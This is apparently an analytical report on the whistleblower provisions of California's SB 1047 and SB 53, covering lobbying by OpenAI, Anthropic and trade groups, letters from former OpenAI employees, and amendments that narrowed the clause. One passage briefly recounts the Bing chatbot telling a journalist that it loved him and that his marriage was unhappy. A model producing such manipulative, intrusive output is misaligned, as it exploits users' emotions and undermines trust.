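In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Among other things, it wanted him to remove the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued guidance on limiting harm. Wiener told an audience at the startup incubator Y Combinator that he was open to removing it. The final bill has no such division, although it keeps a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

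This request affected employees, though it was not about them. In the July version, the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner could pass a whistleblower's complaint to the division, which was also supposed to advise the attorney general on possible violations. Without the division, neither official had a specialist office to turn to. Removing it also eliminated a provision that let its staff report its misconduct to the State Auditor.

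Lawmakers made other changes to the clause in August, and the printed bills do not record who asked for them. The July version would have required every contractor and subcontractor to run its own anonymous channel, which would have been hard to keep anonymous at a firm with a handful of staff. The final text required only the developer to run one and to open it to its contractors' employees on the same terms. It also let developers that chose to send written notices do so once a year instead of every six months.

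The penalty for silencing or punishing a whistleblower changed far more. In July, the maximum was the same as for breaking the safety rules, at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first penalty could have reached $10 million. In the final text, the percentage penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other retaliation, the bill used section 1102.5's maximum of $10,000 per violation.

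The attorney general could still have sought damages, including punitive damages, so a company could not be sure of paying so little. But the Labor Commissioner lost the power to sue under the bill and could only have received and publicised complaints.

Shortly before these amendments, Kokotajlo said he supported SB 1047 partly because of its whistleblower protections. He called the bill a step in the right direction but not enough to prevent the harms he feared. He and Saunders still defended it when they wrote to Newsom later that month.

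After the veto, the National Law Review wrote that the bill's whistleblower provisions "took notable steps" towards addressing the letter's concerns. This seems right for reports to the state, but the clause did much less for people who wanted to speak in public.

### What opponents said about the clause

Opponents of SB 1047 mostly objected to parts of the bill other than its whistleblower clause. In passages quoted by the privacy committee's staff, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements vague and sometimes technically infeasible, and objected to harsh penalties for failing to foresee how others might misuse a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Neither group criticised the whistleblower clause in the quoted passages.

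Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill that barely mentioned the whistleblower clause, according to The Markup. Google declined to comment on the clause, and Meta declined to make its California policy lead available.

OpenAI came closest to giving an argument against the clause. When The Markup asked about it, the company again pointed to its whistleblower policy, which it said let employees go to any government agency. But if OpenAI meant to honour that policy, the clause would have burdened it very little, and employees at other companies needed protection too.

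The companies may have had objections that they did not state publicly. They could lobby in private, and few would have wanted to campaign against whistleblowers so soon after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements.

A reasonable objection was that whether a risk is "unreasonable" is a matter of judgement, so a researcher who lost an argument about a launch could take the same argument to the state. Requiring reasonable cause would have excluded baseless complaints, but not honest disagreements between competent people. Kokotajlo accepted this. "Sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong," he said. He and the other signatories therefore wanted reports to go to independent organisations with the expertise to check them, whereas SB 1047 would have sent them to a prosecutor and a labour regulator.

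## Letters answering OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, about a week before the Assembly voted on it. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered within two days. A year later, when the company asked Newsom to let it satisfy California's rules by other means, Miles Brundage answered quite differently from Saunders and Kokotajlo.

### A matter for Washington

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's position in a letter to Senator Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to pursue it. His main argument was about national security, because SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thought federal agencies had the expertise for this and could handle the international consequences. He argued that if states hired their own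 specialists, they would draw scarce experts away from those agencies.

Kwon also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken America's position against China. He warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state.

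Kwon argued that federal work was already under way, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills that OpenAI supported. One would give congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, and the others would widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. He left the states narrower tasks, such as dealing with deepfakes and biased hiring, and helping to build data centres.

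Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He added that the company had in effect acknowledged that the bill was workable, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. His claim about the provisions was nearly right. Kwon did mention the safety plans and the state bodies that would enforce them, but he objected to California being in charge rather than to what the plans required. He did not mention the whistleblower clause.

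Kwon's best argument is about national security. A state office would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Even Anthropic (2024), in a letter to Newsom of the same date, granted that in theory such matters might belong with the federal government, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that Congress would act in time. But the argument has little bearing on the whistleblower clause, because a law that stops a company from firing an engineer is employment law, and California had long made its own.

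### Five incidents

Saunders and Kokotajlo addressed their reply to Newsom, Senate President pro Tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), dated 23 August, they wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly. They then listed five reasons why the public should not trust it either. A copy dated a day earlier, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), links to their evidence.

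Saunders and Kokotajlo began with the exit agreements, which nobody seriously disputed by then. Altman had admitted in May that the equity provision should never have been in any OpenAI document (Fortune, 2024). But they wrote that OpenAI had made its demand "in the absence of whistleblower protections", which wrongly suggests that SB 1047 would have prevented it. The bill's whistleblower clause dealt only with reports to the state.

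They next claimed that GPT-4 had been released to users in India too early, in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures. They linked to the New York Times article of 4 June, but the allegation there came from Kokotajlo himself, so the link added no independent support. Microsoft, which ran the test in its search engine Bing, eventually admitted that the allegation was true.

It is less clear that OpenAI was to blame. The Indian outlet Madhyamam says that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI's conduct afterwards looks worse. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the company more or less ignored the matter. How much Altman knew is uncertain, since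 Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote only that the model "was deployed", without naming Microsoft.

Their third example also involved a chatbot run by Microsoft. In February 2023 the new Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married, according to Fortune (2023). Roose's newspaper put the exchange on its front page, so this too was common knowledge. The exchange shows that OpenAI's technology could behave alarmingly in a partner's product, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken a promise.

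Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls", which they traced to Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, with a breach that the New York Times reported in July 2024. They also stated as fact that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. That was the account of the colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI had given a different main reason for firing him.

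Lastly, they cited the number of safety researchers who had left, including co-founders. A few days later, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human work. Jan Leike, who had led the research on controlling such systems, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo suspected that others had left for similar reasons but conceded he could not speak for all of them.

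OpenAI told journalists that it strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred them to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). It did not contest any of the five listed incidents in that statement. This does not confirm them, since a company may have good reasons not to argue over a list of its failings. But OpenAI had publicly given a conflicting account of only one of them, the firing.

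Saunders and Kokotajlo concluded that the only reason none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe was that truly dangerous systems did not exist yet. This is a prediction about how OpenAI would behave with a more dangerous model. The incidents, especially the security breach, make it more plausible, but Microsoft was largely responsible for two of them and one was about contracts.

### Their answers to Kwon

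The rest of the letter dealt with OpenAI's arguments. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the federal efforts Kwon had cited did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. By Kwon's own description, those efforts included a testing institute, a research computing programme and an education bill, none of which would help an employee who lost her job for reporting a dangerous model. This was their most important point, because it meant that even someone who preferred federal regulation had no federal substitute for this part of SB 1047. They also wrote that OpenAI knew this perfectly well, which was a guess about motive.

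Their claim that Congress had "explicitly said" it would not pass meaningful AI regulation was less well supported. They cited an article about Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, who had great influence over what the House voted on but could not speak for Congress. They argued more convincingly that if Congress did eventually legislate, it could override California's law, so passing SB 1047 would not stand in its way.

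#### Promises OpenAI had already made

Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition "a betrayal of the plan". As of 2022, he told Goldman, the plan was for AI companies to make voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities, which would then serve as a template for legislation.

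SB 1047 did overlap with the companies' voluntary commitments. Anthropic (2024) noted in a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that 16 companies had committed in Seoul that May to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the bill's central duty was to write and follow such a framework. But the bill also provided for outside audits and lawsuits by the attorney general. OpenAI could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still not want a prosecutor to decide whether it had. Saunders and Kokotajlo had stopped trusting those promises, so for them enforcement was the main reason to have a law. Senator Scott Wiener's office used the same argument for SB 53 a year later, presenting it as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

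#### The threat to leave

They responded to Kwon's warning about an exodus by saying that OpenAI had said the same thing about the European Union's AI Act and had not left. Altman had suggested in May 2023 that the company might pull out of Europe, but he soon backed down. The comparison was weak evidence in August 2024, because the Act had come into force only that month and its main duties for makers of general-purpose models were a year away. It looks stronger now, because OpenAI announced in the summer of 2025, shortly before those duties began, that it would sign the EU's code for complying with them.

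They also pointed out that SB 1047 would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever the company had its offices, so moving would not have freed companies from the law. This addresses Lofgren's fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere, but not her fear that they would stop offering some models to Californians.

### The awkward example of Anthropic

Saunders and Kokotajlo compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. They quoted Anthropic as saying the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". Amodei had written only that the burden was likely feasible for companies like Anthropic, and that he was not certain the bill was worth having.

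They mentioned in passing that they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but not that one of these would have severely narrowed the whistleblower clause. In its July letter, Anthropic asked lawmakers to protect only employees who reported false statements about a company's safety plan or a failure to follow it. With that change, the bill would not have protected an employee who reported a serious danger that the plan did not cover. The legislature had added that protection only three weeks earlier, and Right to Warn had argued for it.

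Anthropic thought the existing wording could encourage spurious complaints, which might leak intellectual property or disrupt a company over matters with little connection to catastrophe. It also wanted to remove every whistleblower duty that mentioned contractors and subcontractors, because those groups might include "anything from data labelers to food vendors".

The objection about contractors had some merit, and the August amendments partly addressed it. But removing contractors altogether would have excluded the specialists whom developers hire to test their models. The objection about leaks is weaker because, as Saunders and Kokotajlo observed, the bill protected only disclosures to government officials. It would not have protected an engineer who gave her employer's secrets to a rival. Anthropic could still argue that answering an unfounded complaint takes time, even if the complaint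 stays confidential.

Wiener kept the broad clause. In its August letter, Anthropic listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among the problems he had not fixed, but thought the burden was probably manageable.

Anthropic, which the two whistleblowers held up as a good example, had tried to remove much of what was new in the clause. OpenAI, which they accused of bad faith, had not mentioned the clause in its letter. But OpenAI opposed the entire bill, while Anthropic had been willing to accept it, so the comparison is fair to how each company negotiated. Someone who read only the whistleblowers' reply would not have guessed that employee protections were a point of disagreement with Anthropic.

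### The employees' statement

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a much larger group signed a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number of signatories at around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while another report counted at least 113. They believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place.

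The second of these claims was more useful to Newsom. The California Chamber of Commerce had called some of the bill's requirements technically infeasible, and people who build and test these models are in a good position to judge that. The signatories included Jan Leike, Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, whose department would have had to deal with the law. The statement did not address Kwon's argument that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

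Axios did not say how many signatories had already left their companies, or how many worked for companies that opposed the bill. Both numbers affect what the total means, because a current OpenAI employee who signed was publicly contradicting her employer, while a current Anthropic employee was more or less agreeing with hers. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, left out the word "former" when they claimed the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in their press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

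In the same release, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees: Saunders; Cullen O'Keefe, who had led policy research; and Jeffrey Wu, who had led work on alignment. By the end of the campaign, the sponsors were using former employees to support the bill publicly.

### OpenAI's proposal of August 2025

By the summer of 2025, Wiener had added duties to publish safety information to SB 53, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom. The letter, from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, is dated 11 August, and the company published it the next day. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not name SB 53 or ask Newsom to stop it. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had done either of two things:

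- signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act
- made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute that Kwon had praised

OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models for risks to national security.

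Many of Lehane's other arguments were familiar from 2024. He warned about inconsistent rules, competition from China and the danger of driving small companies out of California. He compared heavy regulation of AI to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI (2025) said in an accompanying post had made housing dramatically harder to build. He also imagined the Space Race with California's aerospace industry hampered by regulation.

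But OpenAI's position had changed since 2024, when Kwon argued that California should leave frontier models to the federal government. Lehane accepted that the state might have requirements, and asked it to let companies meet them through commitments made elsewhere. He also cited the EU's rules, which Altman had once suggested might drive OpenAI out of Europe, as a reason for California to require nothing more.

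Lehane did not mention whistleblowers either. Taken literally, his proposal would have applied to SB 53's employee protections, which were among the state's requirements, but he may have had only the publishing and reporting duties in mind. Under the literal reading, a developer could have satisfied the whistleblower clause by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, even though such testing would not help a whistleblower who had lost her job.

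### Who annotated the letter

Brundage noticed the letter about three weeks after OpenAI published it. He had spent more than six years at the company, most recently leading a team working on how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. When he left, he said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint to Goldman in August 2024, about the influence of the company's lobbying and communications staff on research.

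In a thread on 1 September 2025, Brundage called the letter "misleading garbage" and said OpenAI's employees ought to know what the company was doing in their name. He did not think the letter deserved a line-by-line response. Mowshowitz reprints the thread in *OpenAI #14*.

It soon got one. An annotated copy of the letter appeared online that month, with critical notes inserted between Lehane's sentences. The copy is unsigned, but Mowshowitz links to it as Brundage's work, and the notes repeat several points from his thread. It therefore seems safe to attribute it to Brundage, who must have changed his mind. (A separate essay, *The Safe Harbor Trap*, on the Substack newsletter nomadsvagabonds, also attacks the proposal at length, as an attempt to get around California's rules.)

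#### What the notes establish

Brundage mainly objected that Lehane had treated three very different things as equivalent. SB 53 would require companies to publish some safety documents. The EU Code asks companies to publish only as far as is "necessary" for particular purposes, and Brundage expected them to lobby for a narrow reading of that word. The agreement with CAISI was voluntary, so OpenAI could leave it at any time or ignore the test results. CAISI was not a regulator, and by Brundage's count it had about 12 technical staff and no director.

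He also noted that Lehane had asked for credit when a company *signs* a framework. A company might sign the EU Code and then break it. If European regulators overlooked the breach, perhaps under pressure from the American government, California would have no way to discover it or act on it. Even a company that followed the Code in Europe could offer Californians less safe models.

This is a strong argument, and it is hard to see how Lehane could answer it without changing his proposal. He could have asked California to accept proof of compliance with an equally strict law. That would have addressed the complaint about duplicated paperwork, which is reasonable for a company that has to report to several governments.

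Some of Brundage's other notes are less convincing. He read the comparison with the environmental law as an implicit threat that OpenAI would leave California, but Lehane had written about rules that might push out smaller developers and startups, and about the state falling behind, which is at most a vague hint about OpenAI. Brundage also objected that Lehane had described OpenAI's mission as building AI that benefits humanity, when it is to *ensure* that AGI benefits humanity. The difference matters because ensuring a good outcome might sometimes mean not building something. But the mistake is easy to make, and Saunders and Kokotajlo had themselves described the mission as "building AGI safely".

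Brundage wrote that OpenAI kept saying it preferred federal rules but had never proposed or supported any that were both reasonably specific and as ambitious as SB 53. Kwon's letter is consistent with his criticism. The federal bills Kwon endorsed in 2024 would have funded testing, research and education, and he mentioned none that would have restricted what OpenAI could do.

### Two kinds of rebuttal

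Saunders and Kokotajlo argued mostly from OpenAI's conduct. They said they had worked there, had watched the company break its own rules, and would not rely on its promises. Readers had to take some of this on trust, and OpenAI could challenge them wherever they stated one side's account as fact. But they explained why California might need a law at all, which a comparison of legal texts cannot do. They also wrote to the people who would decide, before either chamber had cast its final vote.

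Brundage relied on public documents, so his argument did not depend on his having worked on policy at OpenAI, though that background probably brought it more attention. It was better suited to a governor's adviser considering Lehane's proposal than to a newspaper reader unfamiliar with the EU Code. It also came late, after legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. They passed SB 53 on 13 September.

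Nobody has shown that either reply changed a vote or a governor's mind. Both chambers passed SB 1047 after the first letter, but Wiener had already won comfortable majorities, and Newsom vetoed the bill. Brundage more plausibly drew attention to Lehane's letter. OpenAI had posted it on its website, yet Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, describes it as a letter that a former AI policy researcher, presumably Brundage, shared on X in early September.

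He was also freer to speak than the bill's sponsors. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, told Goldman that he had kept quiet about OpenAI's lobbying until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. After the signing, Calvin said Lehane's proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements.

Calvin had another reason to be careful, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him in August 2025, the same month as Lehane's letter. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena while Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The subpoena was part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and demanded, among other things, Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Calvin called this intimidation. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in court, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group, and that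 subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode said it took no money from Musk and handed over nothing.

Kwon's explanation might justify questions about Musk, but it does not obviously justify asking for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI and had argued against Right to Warn's fourth principle in 2024, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo recalled that during the dispute over his exit agreement, he was terrified just by what OpenAI *might* do.

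SB 53 became law without the exemption Lehane had wanted, although it lets the state accept equivalent federal standards for reporting safety incidents. Lehane then wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill, a claim Calvin said was deeply at odds with his experience. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to add rules to the law, according to Fortune (2026).

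## How SB 53's clause was drafted and narrowed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought it regulated the wrong models. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, and he warned that this might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, and ignored whether a model was used to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data.

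The Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted much of Newsom's SB 1047 veto message in their July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Newsom did not mention whistleblowers in the quoted passages. If anything, his main complaint was a reason to broaden the whistleblower clause, since SB 1047's version had left out employees of companies that trained only smaller models.

Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill. Jason Kwon had wanted the federal government to deal with threats to national security, but Newsom thought California had a role too. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, so long as it was based on evidence. He then convened experts to advise him.

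### What the governor's experts said

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report in June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The group observed that whistleblower laws in many industries focus on violations of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be taking an obvious risk without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from fields such as cybersecurity.

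The Right to Warn letter had described the same gap a year earlier, and the group's example closely resembles Kokotajlo's allegation about the test of GPT-4 in India. But the group may have noticed the gap independently, because in the passage that the committee's staff quoted, it relied on a survey of existing whistleblower laws and mentioned neither the letter nor any former employee.

The group also favoured protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

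"May consider" is cautious wording, and SB 53's sponsors made it sound firmer when they told the privacy committee that the report "recommends strengthening whistleblower protections". The report still helped them, because Newsom would have found it awkward to reject an idea his own experts had endorsed. But the clause cannot have come from the report, because the Senate had already passed SB 53 in May with a clause that protected reports of dangers.

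### The clause in four versions

| Version | Who is protected | Harm threshold | What they may report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Employees | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "critical risk"; false or misleading statements about how the company manages such risks | Attorney general; federal authorities; a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
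| 8 July | Employees and corporate officers; also contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | As before | A "catastrophic risk"; a breach of the bill's new transparency rules | As before, and anyone with authority over the employee |
| 17 July | As before | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As before | As before |
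| 5 September | Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents | As before, but from a single incident | A "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the transparency rules | As before, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |

### The version nobody opposed

In March 2025, SB 53 had only two parts, the whistleblower clause and the plan for CalCompute. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it as a slimmed-down version of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The clause applied to companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power.

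Wiener adapted the clause from SB 1047, which had directed reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. SB 53 dropped the commissioner and added federal authorities and colleagues who could investigate the problem. An engineer who first told such a colleague would therefore have been protected from retaliation, which SB 1047 had not expressly provided.

SB 53 also gave her better remedies, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in April. She could sue the company herself and recover her legal fees. The burden of proof could shift to the company, as it can under existing California law, and the company would then have to meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence". A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order in her favour would have to consider whether her treatment might frighten her colleagues into silence.

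The sponsors told the committee that employees should normally be able to raise a danger inside the company first. The bill required an anonymous internal channel, and the sponsors noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes. They said employees needed to be able to go to the government if those processes failed. Right to Warn's fourth principle sets out a similar order, but its last resort is the public rather than the government.

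The clause in the March text prohibited only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped employees from reporting, even though the sponsors had warned that company contracts might do the same. A court might have decided that a confidentiality agreement counted as a policy, but an employee could not have been sure it would.

The committee listed 16 supporting groups and no opponents. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025) records that it put SB 53 on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that a committee passes together. The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

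Trade groups objected to the clause in July, when they wrote to the Assembly about the new transparency duties, but they may have thought the smaller bill was not worth fighting.

### A broader clause in July

On 8 July, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He also rewrote the whistleblower clause, mostly in employees' favour.

The new text defined an employee as anyone "who performs services for an employer", including corporate officers. It also covered contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members if they were involved in assessing or managing catastrophic risk. Ordinary employees did not have to meet that condition.

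Wiener also added "contract" to the list of things a company could not use to prevent a report. This addressed the weakness in the March text and was the change most relevant to people who had left OpenAI with secrecy agreements. But as under SB 1047, a company could still ask a departing employee not to criticise it in public.

A separate provision covered outside firms that a developer hired to test its models for catastrophic risk. The developer could not use the contract to stop such a firm or its staff from warning the attorney general or a federal authority. However, the provision did not forbid the developer from dropping a testing firm that had reported it.

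The privacy committee made further changes on 16 July, and the legislature printed them the next day. The committee halved the number of deaths or serious injuries needed for a risk to count as catastrophic, so employees could report more dangers. The committee's staff explained most of their amendments at length, but not this one.

Another amendment limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. The staff wanted to spare startups the cost of the transparency duties. But since the whistleblower clause applied to the same companies, the amendment also removed protection from employees of smaller developers.

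The committee exempted employees' reports to the attorney general from California's public records law, so journalists and rival companies could not demand copies. The attorney general would instead publish an annual summary without names or trade secrets.

The working group had mentioned a good-faith standard, which Wiener adopted only for the internal channel. An employee who went to the government still needed reasonable cause for her belief.

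### The September cuts

The bill next went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight more staff, at about $2 million a year. According to a summary by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the committee also found that the bill was unclear about who would enforce the whistleblower protections.

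Two days before that committee voted, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. The committee passed the bill 11 to 1 on 29 August, on condition that it be amended. New versions followed on 2 and 5 September, according to LegiScan. The 2 September version already applied the main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, according to an Assembly floor analysis. Wiener narrowed the whistleblower clause in the 5 September version.

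The most important change was to replace "employee" with "covered employee". In July, an accountant who came across alarming test results could have reported them to the attorney general as a danger. In September, she could do so only if her job included responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. (As LawAI points out, any employee could still report a violation of SB 53 itself.)

The new definition also left out contractors. The privacy committee's staff warned in their September analysis that the clause would therefore not protect third parties such as red-teamers and auditors.

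Wiener also narrowed what a covered employee could report. The employee's information previously had to show that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Now it had to indicate a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk.

At the same time, the definition of catastrophic risk became narrower:

- The harm had to come from a single incident. The July text had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct".
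- A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight". In July, it had been enough for a model to "assist in a cyberattack".
- The definition now excluded risks from information that was already publicly accessible in a similar form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

The second change may matter a lot. Suppose an employee learns that a model is very good at helping criminals shut down hospitals' computer systems. The July definition covered this danger if the damage might be large enough. The September definition apparently doesn't cover it if the criminals direct the attack themselves, even though the harm would be the same.

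The September clause was broader in one respect, because it applied to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This restored protection to some employees of smaller companies whom the July revenue threshold had excluded. When Wiener presented the bill to the privacy committee on 11 September, he said that the protections would "apply to smaller models as well".

He did not mention the new limits on who could use them. In the CalMatters transcript of the hearing, he described the clause as protecting "someone who's working at a AI lab" who sees something dangerous. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, praised it for allowing "individuals in these companies" to come forward. Both descriptions were too broad, because the new limits already excluded most employees.

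The committee's members could have found the limits in the staff's analysis. It listed the removal of contractors among the main changes, but the requirement about an employee's job appeared only six pages later, in the detailed description of the bill.

The staff also told members that the clause fell within the jurisdiction of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had "thoroughly analyzed" it. But the Judiciary Committee had approved the bill by mid-July, before the September amendments. The Assembly sent the new text back only to the privacy committee, so the Judiciary Committee did not examine the clause's final wording. This is perhaps the least defensible part of the process, because a limit that excludes most of a company's staff deserves at least one hearing in the committee responsible for it.

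### Who wanted the changes

The privacy committee's staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The opponents' letters contain many of the changes Wiener later made.

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups asked for more protection against abuse of the whistleblower clause. They thought it threatened developers' trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They worried that even the group of people involved in managing serious risks could be large, since it might include anyone who worked on model testing or trust and safety.

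Under the July text, contractors, advisers and the like had to be involved in managing risk to qualify, but employees did not. The coalition seems to have misread the text, assuming that employees had to meet this condition too. In September, Wiener imposed a similar condition on everyone, including employees.

The coalition also objected to calling contractors employees, because courts might later misclassify them. This is a reasonable concern, since employees have many rights that contractors do not. The coalition proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both groups. Wiener created a new term but left contractors out, so the final text gave the coalition more on this point than its letter had asked for.

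The same letter also objected to the words "scheme, or course of conduct", to the coverage of models that could "assist in a cyberattack", and to the coverage of crimes committed with "limited human intervention". It suggested excluding publicly available data and cases where a model did not contribute materially to the harm. The September text addressed all of these complaints at least in part.

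This is good evidence that the trade groups influenced the bill, but not that they alone were responsible, because individual companies could have made the same requests in private. Wiener also refused some of the coalition's requests, such as giving companies 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

The governor's office also took part. Wiener told the privacy committee that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode said the last amendments came from negotiations with both groups. Billen added that these amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. However, they moved the bill further from those recommendations on contractors. Neither man said which changes the administration had requested, so it is unclear whether Newsom's staff had a view on the whistleblower clause.

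#### The argument that existing law was enough

In September, after the cuts, trade groups including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. They now argued that the bill "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for a single industry. Existing law protects employees who report illegal conduct, which the groups considered a clear standard, whereas researchers may disagree about what is dangerous.

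They were right that danger is harder to define than illegality, but their claim that current law already covered AI safety was weak. The Labor Code section they cited is about unsafe working conditions and would not obviously help an engineer whose model endangers people outside the office. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they also cited, is a federal law that mainly protects employees of public companies who report fraud. Neither would reliably protect someone who reported a dangerous model when no law had been broken.

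Anthropic, by contrast, wrote a letter supporting the September version and praised its "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. A year earlier, it had tried to remove protection for reports of such dangers from SB 1047. The new clause was narrower and excluded the contractors whose coverage Anthropic had opposed, which may partly explain the change.

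Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" on the bill. Wiener's staff also acknowledged discussions with TechNet before the legislature voted. Nobody has shown that either organisation wrote the new definition.

#### Encode's explanation

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the fullest public explanation. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. If too many people qualified for protection, he said, more of them might use it unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public but took seriously the companies' wish to keep their trade secrets and not be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

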